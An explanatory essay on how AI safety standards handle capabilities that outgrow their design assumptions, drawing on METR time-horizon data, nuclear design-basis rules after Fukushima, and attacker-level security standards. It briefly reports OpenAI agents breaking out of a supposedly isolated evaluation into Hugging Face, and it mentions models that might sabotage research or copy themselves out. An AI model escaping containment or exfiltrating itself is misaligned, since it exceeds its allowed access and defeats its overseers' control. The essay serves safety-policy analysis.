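# AI safety standards when capabilities outgrow their design assumptions

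## What safety standards assume, and how fast AI capability moves

A safety standard sets out what a product, plant or organisation must do before others accept it as safe enough. Its writers must decide in advance how severe a danger to plan for, such as how high a flood or how skilled an attacker. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a standard that lists the abilities that oblige the company to add safeguards to a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reproduces the framework's text as of December 2025. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives "novice" actors, people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", and it does not release a model at this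 level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

Those few lines assume that the person to worry about is a novice, that the weapon already exists, and that the baseline is a world before capable chatbots. The fixed baseline makes sense because if OpenAI compared each model with last year's, every step could look small while the total grew large. A model that lets an expert devise a highly dangerous new threat falls under a separate "Critical" level, for which OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. The time OpenAI has between the two levels depends on how fast its models improve, so no definition can set it in advance.

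### The terms

Engineers in older fields have names for the parts of a standard like this. The *design basis* is the set of conditions and events that designers explicitly build a system to withstand, such as the highest flood a dyke's builders planned for. An event more severe than that, or of a kind they never considered, is *beyond design basis*, as the 2011 tsunami was for the Fukushima nuclear plant. When the danger is a person, engineers define a *design-basis threat*, an attacker with specified numbers, skills and equipment against whom an operator must show that protection works. OpenAI's novice is roughly a design-basis threat.

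A town behind a dyke illustrates most of the other terms. Suppose the town evacuates when the river is one metre below the top of the dyke. That metre is its *safety margin*, the distance between the point that triggers action and the point at which people expect harm. If evacuation takes six hours from the order, that is the *lead time*, the time needed to put a safeguard in place after deciding to do so. The margin is sufficient only if the river takes longer than six hours to rise that metre. If building upstream makes each decade's floods higher than the last, the town faces a *non-stationary hazard*, one whose probability or severity changes over time, so that future frequencies cannot be inferred from past ones. If the water rises above the level the builders planned for, the town might close its low roads and run the hospital from the upper floors. This is a *degraded mode*, a planned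 state of reduced function for when a design assumption no longer holds.

In AI, the trigger is usually a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a standard requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's High level is one example. METR compared twelve company policies and found such thresholds in nine. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

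A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). For an AI model, the claim might be that it cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Test results would be the evidence, and the argument would explain why failing the tests means the model lacks the ability.

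### Two ways to exceed an assumption

Developers build safeguards such as filters, access rules or sealed test environments for an AI model of a certain ability, but the model can turn out to be more capable than they assumed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation whose designers assumed the agents were isolated. OpenAI responded partly by moving people to safety work. It reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that documented work on safety and alignment at the company rose by 77% between January and September, growing faster after the incident.

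Attackers who use AI can also outgrow the defences of sectors that don't build it. A hospital or water company chooses its protection against the attackers of the day, and a general-purpose model can then give many people skills that few had. Cryptography may be an example. In December 2026 the commentator thezvi, in *AI #197*, reported a joint statement by three US government bodies on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Thezvi discusses the news together with AI's unforeseen abilities but was still waiting for the situation to become clear, so AI's role in those advances is an open question.

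The difference matters because it determines who can act. A developer whose model outgrows its safeguards can withhold the model, retrain it or limit who uses it, but a water company has none of these options. Its equipment may stay in service for decades, and one developer's restraint does not help the company if another releases a similar model.

### How fast capability has grown

The best-known yardstick is METR's *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times; for the rest it relies on estimates. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. Written out, the chance of success on a task that takes a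 human *t* minutes is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(b·ln t − a)),

where *a* reflects the model's general ability and *b* how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which p = 0.5, which gives ln t = a/b. For an 80% horizon the curve must stand higher, so the task must be shorter: about five times shorter in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure. A 50% horizon does not mean a coin toss on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always solved about a third, never solved another third and was erratic on the rest.

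The 2025 paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR published an update, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes, compared with 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and less than 4 for GPT-4. The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. The last column of the table is calculated from the column before it.

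| Trend since | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks | Growth per year at the January 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Later estimates of the doubling time are near four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes similar measurements for cyber tasks and has shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. At four months per doubling, the time horizon grows eightfold in a year, and a year is not long for a large organisation to replace a safeguard.

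Forecasters who follow these numbers closely have underestimated them. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 95% confidence interval for that measurement was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the suite were long enough to distinguish between strong models. METR has since marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

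ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human task times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) also warns that correcting for noise in task lengths might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. This is awkward for people writing standards, because how fast capability is growing is better known than the level their assumptions should start from.

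Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Models crossed that easier range around 2024, which may explain some of the speed in the 89-day figure but cannot explain all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, both have time horizons above that range, and the rise from 60 minutes to 320 between them amounts to a doubling about every 3.7 months.

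The pace of improvement may be rising. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main figures from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They estimated that in October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the company's research and were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. If they are right, even a standard that allows for steady exponential growth will fall behind.

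Outsiders cannot check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports criticism that METR depends on the company's cooperation for access. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

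### The case for steadier growth

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores on many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Progress on this scale looks linear. Epoch's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Linear progress on the index is still fast. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months. The index shows little sign of runaway growth since 2024, but its rate of progress is consistent with the growth in horizons.

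Some forecasters expect that rate to fall. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January update, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers can't keep expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, as quickly once it takes up a sizable share of all computing spending. METR's researchers saw nothing that would greatly slow progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but they said they had little confidence in that conclusion.

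Naam objects to the benchmark as a measure of progress. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published on their staff's use of AI, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the benchmark gives task lengths 33 times greater for OpenAI and 41 times greater for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. Yet OpenAI's numbers still show rapid improvement. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

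### Why a time horizon does not measure danger

METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score it. The results therefore don't directly measure ability in biology, the subject of OpenAI's threshold, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Models also do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests that November, and one task was to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

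A model's danger depends on many things its time horizon doesn't measure, such as what the model tends to do, who can access it, what safeguards it has and how well the target defends itself. Users also need different success rates. A firm that wants to hand over its accounts to a model needs a rate near 99%, which METR does not report because measuring it would take many more tasks. An attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a rate far below 50%. Many attacks also have a clear test of success, like benchmark tasks and unlike choosing a research direction, so Naam's discount for messy office work may be wrong for misuse.

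### Assurance for designs that do not stay fixed

Even a perfect measure of ability would fit poorly with the usual way of certifying safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power build to a precise specification, analyse how each part could fail and test the result against fixed requirements. The safety argument then stays largely the same until the next design change or certification cycle. AI developers instead train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. Some behaviours appear only in real use or in tests that resemble it.

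A model's capabilities also depend on the software around it. When METR moved its tests from one software framework to another, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78 minutes on the same tasks. These shifts are small compared with the growth between model generations, and noise explains part of them, but METR found a statistically significant difference in both models' scores. Further training can also change a model, and a company that builds on another firm's model may not know that the supplier has updated it.

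Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, dispute that the older method is at fault. They argue that a proper safety case starts with development and continues until the system goes out of service. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and tests before release are only one step. In their view, AI researchers have borrowed the name and kept mainly the last step, an argument at release that testers found nothing wrong. That criticism is fair, and it answers the charge that safety cases must be static. But an engine maker knows when it has changed the engine and can reopen the safety case that day, whereas an AI system can become more capable because someone else has connected a new tool or updated the underlying model. Measuring the new capabilities then takes more time. A METR evaluation typically needs at least one to two weeks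 per model, and METR's results page, whose latest logged update is from May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models that have no horizon yet.

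## How nuclear safety sets a design basis and provides for events beyond it

Nobody can test a finished reactor against the worst earthquake or flood it will ever face, so its designers choose one and show by calculation that the plant would withstand it. In the United States, their choice must meet the minimum requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces.

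### From a list of events to a design basis

The work starts with a list of *initiating events*, the faults and external events that could disturb a running reactor. The criteria class the loss of all power from the grid as an "anticipated operational occurrence", meaning that it is expected at least once in a plant's life. A cooling-water pipe may never break at a given plant, but designers must assume that it does. The list also includes earthquakes, tornadoes, floods and tsunamis.

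Designers then pick the most severe event from each group that the plant must withstand. For pipe breaks, the criteria specify that the largest pipe in the cooling system breaks clean through and water escapes from both ends. No single break could release water faster, so the accident has a natural upper limit.

Floods and earthquakes have no such upper limit. Under Criterion 2, designers start with the most severe event recorded at or around the site, then add "sufficient margin for the limited accuracy, quantity, and period of time" of the data.

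A short calculation shows why the record alone is not enough. Suppose a site has flood records for *n* years, the plant will run for *m* years, and each year's highest flood is an independent draw from the same distribution. The highest flood of all *n* + *m* years is equally likely to fall in any one of them, so the chance that it falls within the plant's lifetime is

P = m / (n + m).

With 100 years of records and 40 years of operation, the chance that water tops a wall built to the record height is 40/140, or 29%, even if the climate and the river do not change.

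Criterion 2 sets no figure for the margin, but it requires designers to combine the effects of the natural event with those of normal operation and accidents, and to consider how important each safety function is. Draft NRC guidance turns the last point into a graded rule, under which components whose failure would have worse consequences must withstand rarer events.

Finally, designers show that the plant survives, using pessimistic assumptions throughout. They must also assume that some component fails at the worst moment and show that the safety systems still work. If one event disables several components, those failures together count as a single failure under the criteria.

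Every design basis excludes some events. One licensing method for advanced reactors sets the lower limit of the design basis at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. An event of that frequency has a 0.6% chance of occurring at a given plant over 60 years of operation, and about a 45% chance of occurring at least once across 100 such plants at unrelated sites. An operator can therefore reasonably call such an event remote, even though it is a realistic prospect for the industry as a whole.

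### Fukushima Daiichi

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant on the assumption that no tsunami would exceed about 5.7 metres. TRT World's *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster* reports that a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck offshore on 11 March 2011 and sent waves of up to 14 metres over the site.

The earthquake had already cut the plant off from the grid. Designers had provided for that, and the emergency diesel generators started. Then the tsunami flooded the seawater cooling pumps, the switchboards that distributed power, and most of the generators. Two air-cooled generators in a separate building stayed dry but could not supply power because their switchboards had flooded. Three reactors melted down, and at one point the accident had displaced more than 160,000 people.

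An internal TEPCO study, drawing on a government report, had estimated that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Prosecutors later argued that executives had also seen data indicating that a tsunami above 10 metres could cut the power and lead to a major disaster. If such a wave could do that, the plant had a *cliff edge*, a point past which a small increase in severity causes a large increase in damage. A nine-metre wave would have been alarming but manageable, while one a few metres higher could disable nearly every means of cooling the reactors.

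Within three months, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, criticised TEPCO for ignoring warnings from its own scientists, according to Inside Climate News' *Japan Failed to Heed Warnings About Tsunami Risk at Nuclear Plants* (2011). The IAEA's final report, which The Japan Times (2015) obtained before publication, added that nobody had fully evaluated some of the plant's weaknesses with a probabilistic safety assessment, a calculation of how likely each chain of failures is. TEPCO had guidelines for severe accidents, but they did not cover the loss of power and cooling at several reactors at once.

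### Whether anyone could have foreseen the wave

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the Fukushima disaster could have been prevented. In 2018 the Tokyo District Court held both TEPCO and the government responsible and found that better precautions could have prevented it. The Supreme Court cleared the government in June 2022. According to TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees*, the Supreme Court's view was that a disaster from a tsunami that high was neither foreseeable nor preventable.

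Courts also reached different conclusions about the executives. A criminal court acquitted three of them in 2019. A civil court ordered four to pay ¥13 trillion in 2022, but the Tokyo High Court overturned that order in June 2025, finding that they could not reasonably have predicted the tsunami, as *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay some evacuees about ¥90 million in total and again cleared the state. The plaintiffs said they would appeal.

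Much of the argument is about how reliable the 15.7-metre estimate was. The former executives said that they could not trust the information they had, and one of them told the court that "it is difficult to deal with issues that are uncertain and obscure". This has some force as a defence against a charge of negligence, but doubts about the estimate did not make it safe to set the design basis at 5.7 metres. Under Criterion 2, which did not bind TEPCO, poor data is a reason for a larger margin.

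The Tokyo High Court also concluded that the plant would have flooded even if the ministry had ordered a higher seawall based on the estimates of the time. That may be true of a wall, whose value depends on where and how high the water comes. Watertight rooms, or a generator and its switchboard on higher ground, would have helped against a wide range of waves without an accurate forecast. The courts had to decide who was liable, and their rulings do not settle whether the assumption was sound. The evidence on that question favours the critics, because TEPCO kept a design basis that its own staff had given it reason to doubt.

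### Layers that fail together

Nuclear plants use *defence in depth*, which means having several layers of protection so that if one fails, another still prevents the accident or limits the harm. A reactor has systems that shut it down, others that cool it afterwards, a containment building around it and an evacuation plan for the people nearby.

The attraction of layers lies in multiplication. If each of two layers fails 1 time in 100 and the failures have nothing to do with each other, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that 10% of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood. Write *p* for the chance that one layer fails and *β* for the shared fraction. The chance that both fail is then approximately

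P = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.00108,

or about 1 in 925. That is nearly eleven times worse than the independent case, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. The table extends the sum to a third layer, on the assumption that the shared cause disables every layer.

| Number of layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 10% of failures are shared |
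|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The third layer adds almost nothing. Halving the shared fraction to 5% helps more, bringing the two-layer figure to about 1 in 1,700.

The shared fraction also depends on the event. In normal operation, two diesel generators fail for separate reasons, and an engineer who studied years of maintenance logs might estimate the fraction as quite low. When a 14-metre wave hits, it is close to 100%. An average from normal operation is therefore a poor guide to the events in which the layers matter most.

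The US criteria address the problem only in part. Criterion 22 requires diversity in design and operating principles "to the extent practical", and Criterion 26 requires two independent systems, based on different principles, to control the nuclear reaction. Criterion 17 requires two physically independent circuits from the grid but allows them to share a switchyard. The introduction to the criteria still lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters that need further development.

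An IAEA mission that visited Japan in May and June 2011 concluded that the defence in depth against tsunamis had been insufficient. SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report* reproduces the agency's later recommendation to keep defence in depth and strengthen every layer through independence, redundancy and diversity, so that one hazard does not challenge them all. The agency also noted that operators had lost their instruments and could see little of what was happening inside the reactors.

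### What regulators added for events beyond the design basis

After Fukushima, many plants reassessed their hazards. But even a larger design-basis tsunami could prove too small, so regulators also began to ask what would happen if a tsunami exceeded it.

The IAEA's design requirements, issued in 2012 and revised in 2016, require designers to plan for some accidents more severe than the design basis, known as *design extension conditions*. Some of these accidents involve a melted core. Designers may analyse them with realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones, but must keep any release of radioactivity within acceptable limits. Before these requirements, such accidents were often left to emergency planners.

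The European Union called for "stress tests" of its nuclear plants within weeks of the accident. Operators assumed increasingly severe earthquakes and floods and worked out what would fail first and at what severity fuel damage would become unavoidable. They also assumed that the plant lost its defences one after another, however unlikely that was, and calculated how much time staff would have to respond. National regulators checked the results, and reviewers from other countries then checked the regulators' reports, finishing in April 2012.

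Such a test shows what happens to a plant beyond its design basis, which an ordinary safety demonstration does not. Suppose two plants both withstand their design-basis flood of five metres, but at six metres one loses a storeroom and the other loses all its cooling. Both meet the same standard, and only a test beyond five metres reveals the second plant's cliff edge, where a slightly higher flood causes a much worse failure.

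On 12 March 2012, a year after the tsunami, the US NRC ordered every plant to have strategies for external events beyond its design basis. The industry responded with FLEX ("diverse and flexible coping strategies"), which relies on portable pumps and generators that staff can connect wherever a plant needs them. Plants first use installed equipment that still works, then portable equipment kept on site, and finally supplies from elsewhere.

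The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), published on 9 August, turned the requirements into a general rule. The rule, codified as *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* (10 CFR 50.155), requires operators to assume that the plant has lost all alternating-current power and, at the same time, normal access to the sea, river or other body of water that carries its heat away. It does not specify a wave height or earthquake magnitude. Under those conditions, operators must be able to maintain or restore core cooling, containment and cooling of the spent fuel pools. They must also plan for outside help that can sustain those functions indefinitely, train the staff involved, and provide instruments for reading the pools' water level remotely.

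This way of planning avoids the weakest part of the older method, because an operator who prepares for the loss of power, whatever natural event causes it, does not need to forecast the event correctly. It still depends partly on the forecast, because the rule requires "reasonable" protection of the portable equipment only against natural phenomena as severe as those in the plant's original design basis. If operators store the pumps where a larger flood can reach them, the flood that disables the plant may disable the pumps too.

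Equipment and plans for rare events also deteriorate when nobody uses them. According to an NRC paper, inspectors found in 2011 that some operators had not paid adequate attention to maintaining their severe-accident guidelines, though the operators had since corrected this. The emergency order took one year and the permanent rule, issued in 2019, took more than eight. The rule set deadlines of September 2021 for some plants and September 2022 for others, and the NRC withdrew its original orders on the later date.

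### Sorting events by how often they occur

US regulators are reconsidering where the design basis should end. In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed adding "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to the agency's basic list of reactor definitions, which had included neither. The agency would sort events mainly by how frequently the initiating event occurs. Applicants would still use pessimistic assumptions to analyze design-basis events. For rarer events, according to the NRC's August 2026 slides, they could use realistic calculations if they evaluated the main uncertainties and any cliff edges, where a small change in conditions makes the outcome much worse. Events rarer still would receive no regulatory treatment unless a specific regulation required it.

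The NRC would keep its existing rules for some unusual accidents, including the loss of all alternating-current power, because it argues that they already work without the full design-basis treatment. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the proposal would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC estimated that the proposal would save the agency and the industry a total of $1.86 billion, and planned to publish the final rule in December 2026.

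Sorting events by frequency saves effort when the frequencies are well known, as they are for many equipment faults. It is riskier for an event like the Fukushima tsunami, whose frequency was disputed. An analyst who believed the lower estimate could put such a wave in the category that needs no treatment. The analyst would then not have to check it for cliff edges, because that requirement applies only to events that have not been screened out.

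### What carries over to AI

Criterion 2 starts from the historical record, which is of little use for AI. If regulators had three years of records on incidents with capable AI agents, the formula above would give a 1 in 4 chance that next year's worst incident would exceed any on record, even if nothing changed. Because capabilities are rising, the true probability is higher, and no one can calculate it from the record. Flood engineers' methods for hazards with a rising trend fit this part of the problem better.

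Unlike natural hazards such as tsunamis, attackers also adapt. They may probe a model's safeguards for weeks and then publish what worked. An attack can go from unheard of to common in days, which makes it hard to classify by frequency. Security engineers usually specify the attacker they are defending against instead. The nuclear industry has tried to combine the two approaches. Sandia National Laboratories' *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024) applies reactor safety methods to cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Analysts can trace which components an attacker would need to disable because a plant's layout is known, but nobody has a comparable diagram of a large AI model.

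Criterion 2's treatment of poor data applies well to AI. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had a very wide confidence interval, and a designer following the logic of Criterion 2 would choose safeguards for a model near the top of that range. Many discussions of AI progress use the central estimate, which is sensible for a forecast but too low for a design basis.

Planning for the loss of a function may be the most useful part of the nuclear approach. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a rule modelled on 10 CFR 50.155 would have required OpenAI's evaluators to assume that the agents' isolation had failed, for whatever reason, and to show that they could still detect and stop the agents. The evaluators would not have needed to predict how capable the agents were or which weakness the agents would find.

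Nuclear stress tests can be partly adapted to AI. Testers can give a model more attempts, more computing power or better tools, and can remove its safeguards one at a time, until the outcome changes sharply. A hydraulic engineer can calculate the effect of a flood that has never occurred, but AI testers have no equivalent method for a model that does not exist yet. They can therefore find the cliff edges in current models but may miss those that next year's model will reach.

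Shared failures are a bigger problem for AI than for reactors. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a filter built from the same model, both may misread the same disguised request. Attackers will search for such requests, so the fraction of failures the two safeguards share tends to rise as attackers try harder. Criterion 22 calls for different operating principles, which suggests a better combination, such as a text filter and strict limits on what the model can connect to, since neither relies on the other being right.

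FLEX itself is harder to apply to AI. It works because staff usually have some hours after a reactor shuts down to connect a pump, and because restoring cooling stops the damage. An AI agent can act in seconds, and once someone has stolen and copied a model, no equipment brought in from outside can get it back.

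## Standards that assume a level of attacker

Because attackers adapt to defences, nuclear plants plan their security around a design-basis threat, the attacker their regulator has chosen for them to defend against. How much protection a plant needs depends on that choice.

### The attacker a nuclear plant must defeat

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides which threats nuclear plants must defend against. The *Purpose and scope* section of the nuclear security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations gives a public outline of those threats. The text in force in July 2026 describes attackers with military training who are "willing to kill or be killed" and know which equipment to destroy. They carry explosives and silenced automatic weapons, may strike from several directions at once, and have help from someone inside the plant. Plants must also be ready for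 vehicle bombs on land and water. The last threat listed is "a cyber attack", with no description of the attacker's skill, tools or aims.

The outline omits the number of attackers and the size of the bomb, which the NRC keeps secret because the details could help terrorists. Each plant's owner writes a security plan for the NRC to approve and provides its own armed guards. The NRC then stages mock assaults to test whether the guards can stop the attacker it specified.

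*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains how the NRC chose that attacker. The NRC reviews the terrorist threat every six months, but by 2006 it had revised the design-basis threat only twice since the late 1970s, both times after an attack. It added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear site that year. In April 2003, after the September 2001 attacks, it increased the number of attackers, expanded their weapons and enlarged the bomb.

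NRC staff derived the new number partly from the size of terrorist cells around the world, and assumed that cells would not combine to attack one plant. The weapons were more contentious. The nuclear industry objected that some items on the staff's draft list would cost too much to defend against, or were typical of a foreign enemy that the government should stop. The staff dropped some of these weapons. The NRC's commissioners also rejected two weapons that the staff thought attackers could plausibly use.

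NRC officials told GAO that the staff had changed the list after further analysis, not because of the industry's objections. GAO found the process generally logical, but said it looked as though the industry's view of what was feasible had shaped the definition of the threat. The commissioners also had no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against. Officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

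The dispute arose because the NRC used one list to answer both what attackers can do and what a plant's owner should have to stop. The first question is a matter of intelligence, and its answer changes as attackers acquire new tools, while the second is a matter of policy and cost. If a weapon is missing from the list, nobody outside the agency can tell whether the NRC left it out because attackers are unlikely to have it or because defending against it is too expensive. New intelligence about the weapon would oblige the NRC to revise the list only in the first case.

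The revision also took a long time to reach the plants. The NRC issued the new threat description 19 months after the September attacks and gave owners another 18 months, until 29 October 2004, to make the changes in their security plans. By November 2005, it had staged mock assaults at 20 of the 65 sites. The regulation did not include cyber attacks until a rule published in March 2007, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* page on the status of its recommendations.

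### Who is responsible for stronger attackers

In 2003 the NRC called its new design-basis threat "the largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to defend against under existing law, as the Congressional Research Service (2008) reports. The NRC does not claim that this is the worst attack possible. The rules at the time called for a nominal ten armed responders at each site, with a minimum of five. Such a force cannot be expected to stop an air attack, and the NRC works with the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the aviation authorities on responding to such threats.

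An older rule goes further and exempts plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". The NRC adopted it in 1967 with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida reactor in mind. The agency did not use this rule in 2003 to excuse plants from defending against al-Qaeda. Still, the two provisions make the owner responsible for stopping attackers up to a specified strength and the state responsible for anyone stronger.

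In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed rewriting its security rules. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) gives efficiency as the aim, under a presidential order to reform the agency. The NRC's chairman said the existing rules reflected past threats and technologies, and the agency's announcement described a framework based on performance and "credible" risks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the plan would let owners dramatically weaken their protection to save money. A rule based on performance can be stricter or looser than a list of required fences and guards, depending on how strong an attacker the plant must defeat. The meaning of "credible" therefore matters as much in this proposal as the meaning of "reasonable" did in 2003.

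### Levels of attacker in industry and AI

Most organisations do not need to defend against trained commandos, so other standards let them choose which attacker to plan for. IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the control systems that run factories, power grids and waterworks, grades protection by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. The owner divides a plant into zones, sets a target level for each, and compares the target with what the installed equipment achieves. The owner usually makes this choice of attacker, rather than the regulator as in the NRC's system.

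The research organisation RAND proposed five similar levels for AI companies in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A company at a given RAND level can probably stop attackers of that class, though at level 5 RAND claims only that it plausibly could. The two scales below are separate, so IEC level 3 is not equivalent to RAND level 3.

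| Level | Attacker in IEC 62443 | Attacker in RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who breaks the rules casually or by accident | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Simple means, few resources, general skills, low motivation | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, specialist skills, moderate motivation | About ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider |
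| 4 | Sophisticated means, extended resources, specialist skills, high motivation | About 100 people with a year, up to $10 million and a state's support |
| 5 | No such level | About 1,000 people with years, up to $1 billion and access built up over decades |

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote a draft standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The first version covers measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as secure buildings and new security features in AI chips. It requires the network that holds the most capable models to be physically separate from the internet. The model weights sit in smaller enclaves inside that network, and each enclave's outgoing connections can carry only a limited amount of data.

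The paper expresses doubt that companies can do all of this alone. It leaves open whether private background checks can ever be good enough or whether companies need the government's help with vetting. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) is firmer, stating that level 5 requires powers and secure sites that only governments have. It adds that a company pays for each costly extra layer but receives only part of the benefit, because much of it goes to national security. This position resembles the nuclear industry's argument that foreign enemies are the government's responsibility.

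The NRC limited its attacker to what a private force could reasonably defeat, whereas Thiergart and colleagues described the strongest attacker first and then identified where private defences might fail. Their approach is better when attackers are improving, because everyone can see what remains unprotected. However, it doesn't settle who will protect what remains, and their draft standard is voluntary.

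The draft's design-basis threat is a powerful state. It recognises that an AI model might try to sabotage research or copy itself out, but this version contains no measures specific to such a model. The draft says that many of the defences overlap and that later versions will probably address the problem more directly.

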